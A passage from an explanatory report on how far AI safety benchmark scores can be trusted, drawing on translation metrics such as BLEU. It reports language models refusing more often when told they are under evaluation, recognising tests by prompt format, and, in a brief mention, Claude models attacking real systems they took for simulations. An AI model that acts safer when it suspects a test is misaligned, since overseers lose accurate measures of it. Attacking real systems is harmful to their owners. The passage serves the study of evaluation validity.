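| a standalone request | 47.5% | 6.4% |

The model's refusal rate was 11.8 percentage points higher in the evaluation version than in the standalone one, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The comparison with live users matters more for predicting real use, and there the refusal gap was only 4.3 points and not statistically significant. The model did give fewer harmful responses in the evaluation version, and no request showed the opposite pattern, but a single request produced 29 of the 48 harmful responses.

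Three other models, Mistral-Small-3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, tended in the opposite direction, refusing 9 to 20 points less often in the evaluation version than in the live one, so a test might make them look more dangerous than they are in use. These differences between models mostly disappeared when Burnat and Davidson switched to Llama Guard 3 as the judge, although OLMo still gave fewer harmful responses in the evaluation version. The first judge scored whether the response helped with the harmful task, while Llama Guard scored whether the text contained unsafe material. Burnat and Davidson describe the study as a pilot and plan a version with 480 requests.

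Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used HarmBench requests with 35 open models. They measured compliance with both a language model and a keyword list:

| added to the request | compliance, language model as judge | compliance, keyword list |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| a statement that a grader will assess the response | 13.2% | 17.4% |
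| a statement that the situation is real | 12.2% | 17.3% |

These averages don't support Nayan and colleagues' argument that benchmarks make models look safer than they are in use. The models were slightly more careful when told the situation was real than when told about a grader, and both statements may simply have made them more cautious. The table does show that an evaluator who used the keyword list would have missed most of the effect.

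A model's ability to recognise a test may also depend on superficial features. In another experiment by the same team, 24 of 37 models distinguished test conversations from ordinary ones better than chance. But Gemma 2 9B, one of the better models, fell almost to chance when the prompts' format no longer revealed their purpose. If models recognise tests by their format, a standard format probably makes recognition easier, which is another drawback of standardising.

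The kind of test that a model suspects may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between taking a harmful request for a test of ability and taking it for a test of safety, and reports that suspecting a test of ability predicts compliance. It is unclear whether the suspicion causes the behaviour. When the researchers restarted Qwen3-32B just before it mentioned a test, it made the same kind of remark again in 66% of cases. The prompt and the earlier reasoning therefore seem to matter more than the remark.

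The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. In the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, Claude models attacked real systems that they took for simulated ones.

### Training towards the score

Developers also use scores to build their systems, which can weaken the link between a score and what it is supposed to measure. Most of the automatic systems in the 2005 Arabic-English competition were tuned to maximize BLEU. This may partly explain why they scored higher on BLEU than the edited entry that readers preferred.

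Microsoft's data provide a clearer example. During development, the company's translation team dropped new versions of its systems that lowered BLEU, and asked people to rate only the rest. Kocmi and colleagues compared how well metrics agreed with human raters on these successive versions and on pairs of a Microsoft system and an outside one:

| metric | two Microsoft versions (161 pairs) | Microsoft and outside system (246 pairs) |
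|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| COMET | 98.1% | 98.4% |

BLEU looks almost perfect in the first column, probably because raters never saw the versions that had been wrongly rejected based on their BLEU scores. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that they had probably discarded better systems. They call the evidence indirect, because nobody rated the discarded versions and the remaining pairs may have been easy for every metric. Replacing BLEU with a metric such as COMET does not remove the risk, since developers can also select translations that COMET scores too highly.

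For safety, there is less direct evidence. Burnat and Davidson tested OLMo-3 before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Their results imply these refusal rates:

| how the prompt introduced the request | before | after | increase (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety evaluation | 25.7% | 59.3% | 33.6 |
| live user | 36.4% | 55.0% | 18.6 |
| standalone request | 25.7% | 47.5% | 21.8 |

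Training raised refusals most when the prompt mentioned a safety evaluation. One would expect this if a developer had trained a model to do well on tests, but it does not show that the Allen Institute did so. The cause could be something else in the training data, and the result comes from one model and 20 requests.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of development. *Olmo 3* reports that the team ran one set of safety benchmarks during training and held out four others, including StrongREJECT and BBQ, to test the models. Good results on the held-out tests are better evidence, although these tests may share weaknesses with the first set, such as rewarding refusal.

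### Which decisions need a valid measure first

Some decisions require only that a measure is wrong by a similar amount for every model. Suppose a judge misses half of the harmful responses from each of two models and raises no false alarms:

| | measured harmful-response rate | true rate |
|---|---|---|
| model A | 3% | 6% |
| model B | 4% | 8% |

A customer choosing between the models would correctly conclude that A is safer. But a developer that releases only models with a rate below 5% would approve both, although their actual rates exceed that limit.

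To rank models by safety, evaluators mainly need comparable scores, as long as the measure has some connection with safety and does not favour one of the models. BLEU met the equivalent condition for translation when the systems were similar, but not when one of them was Systran.

Tracking a trend also requires the measure's errors to stay the same over time. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer that unknowingly includes a benchmark in the training data of a new model version. The developer tests both versions the same way, but the new version's score partly reflects memorized test items. Even a sound trend can be misread, as when general ability raises a TruthfulQA score and readers take the increase as greater truthfulness.

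Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release first requires a valid measure. The requests have to represent the dangers being tested, someone has to check the judge's errors against human labels, and the model has to behave in the test much as it does in use. Reiter compares BLEU with the substitute measures that medical researchers use, such as the amount of virus in an AIDS patient's blood. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments takes such measures seriously only if reliable studies show that they correlate well enough with patients' actual outcomes.

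Reiter reviewed 34 papers and found little evidence that BLEU scores predict how useful a system's output is to people. Only one paper compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and the correlations were all low or negative. None measured the effect on real users. Reiter suggested that companies publish how well BLEU agrees with their own tests on customers. AI companies could likewise publish how well their benchmark scores predict the rate of harmful responses after release.

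Deciding not to release a model can require much less evidence than deciding to release it. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming can serve as an existence proof, showing that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs. If testers get working instructions for a biological weapon from the model, the developer has reason to hold it back whatever its score.
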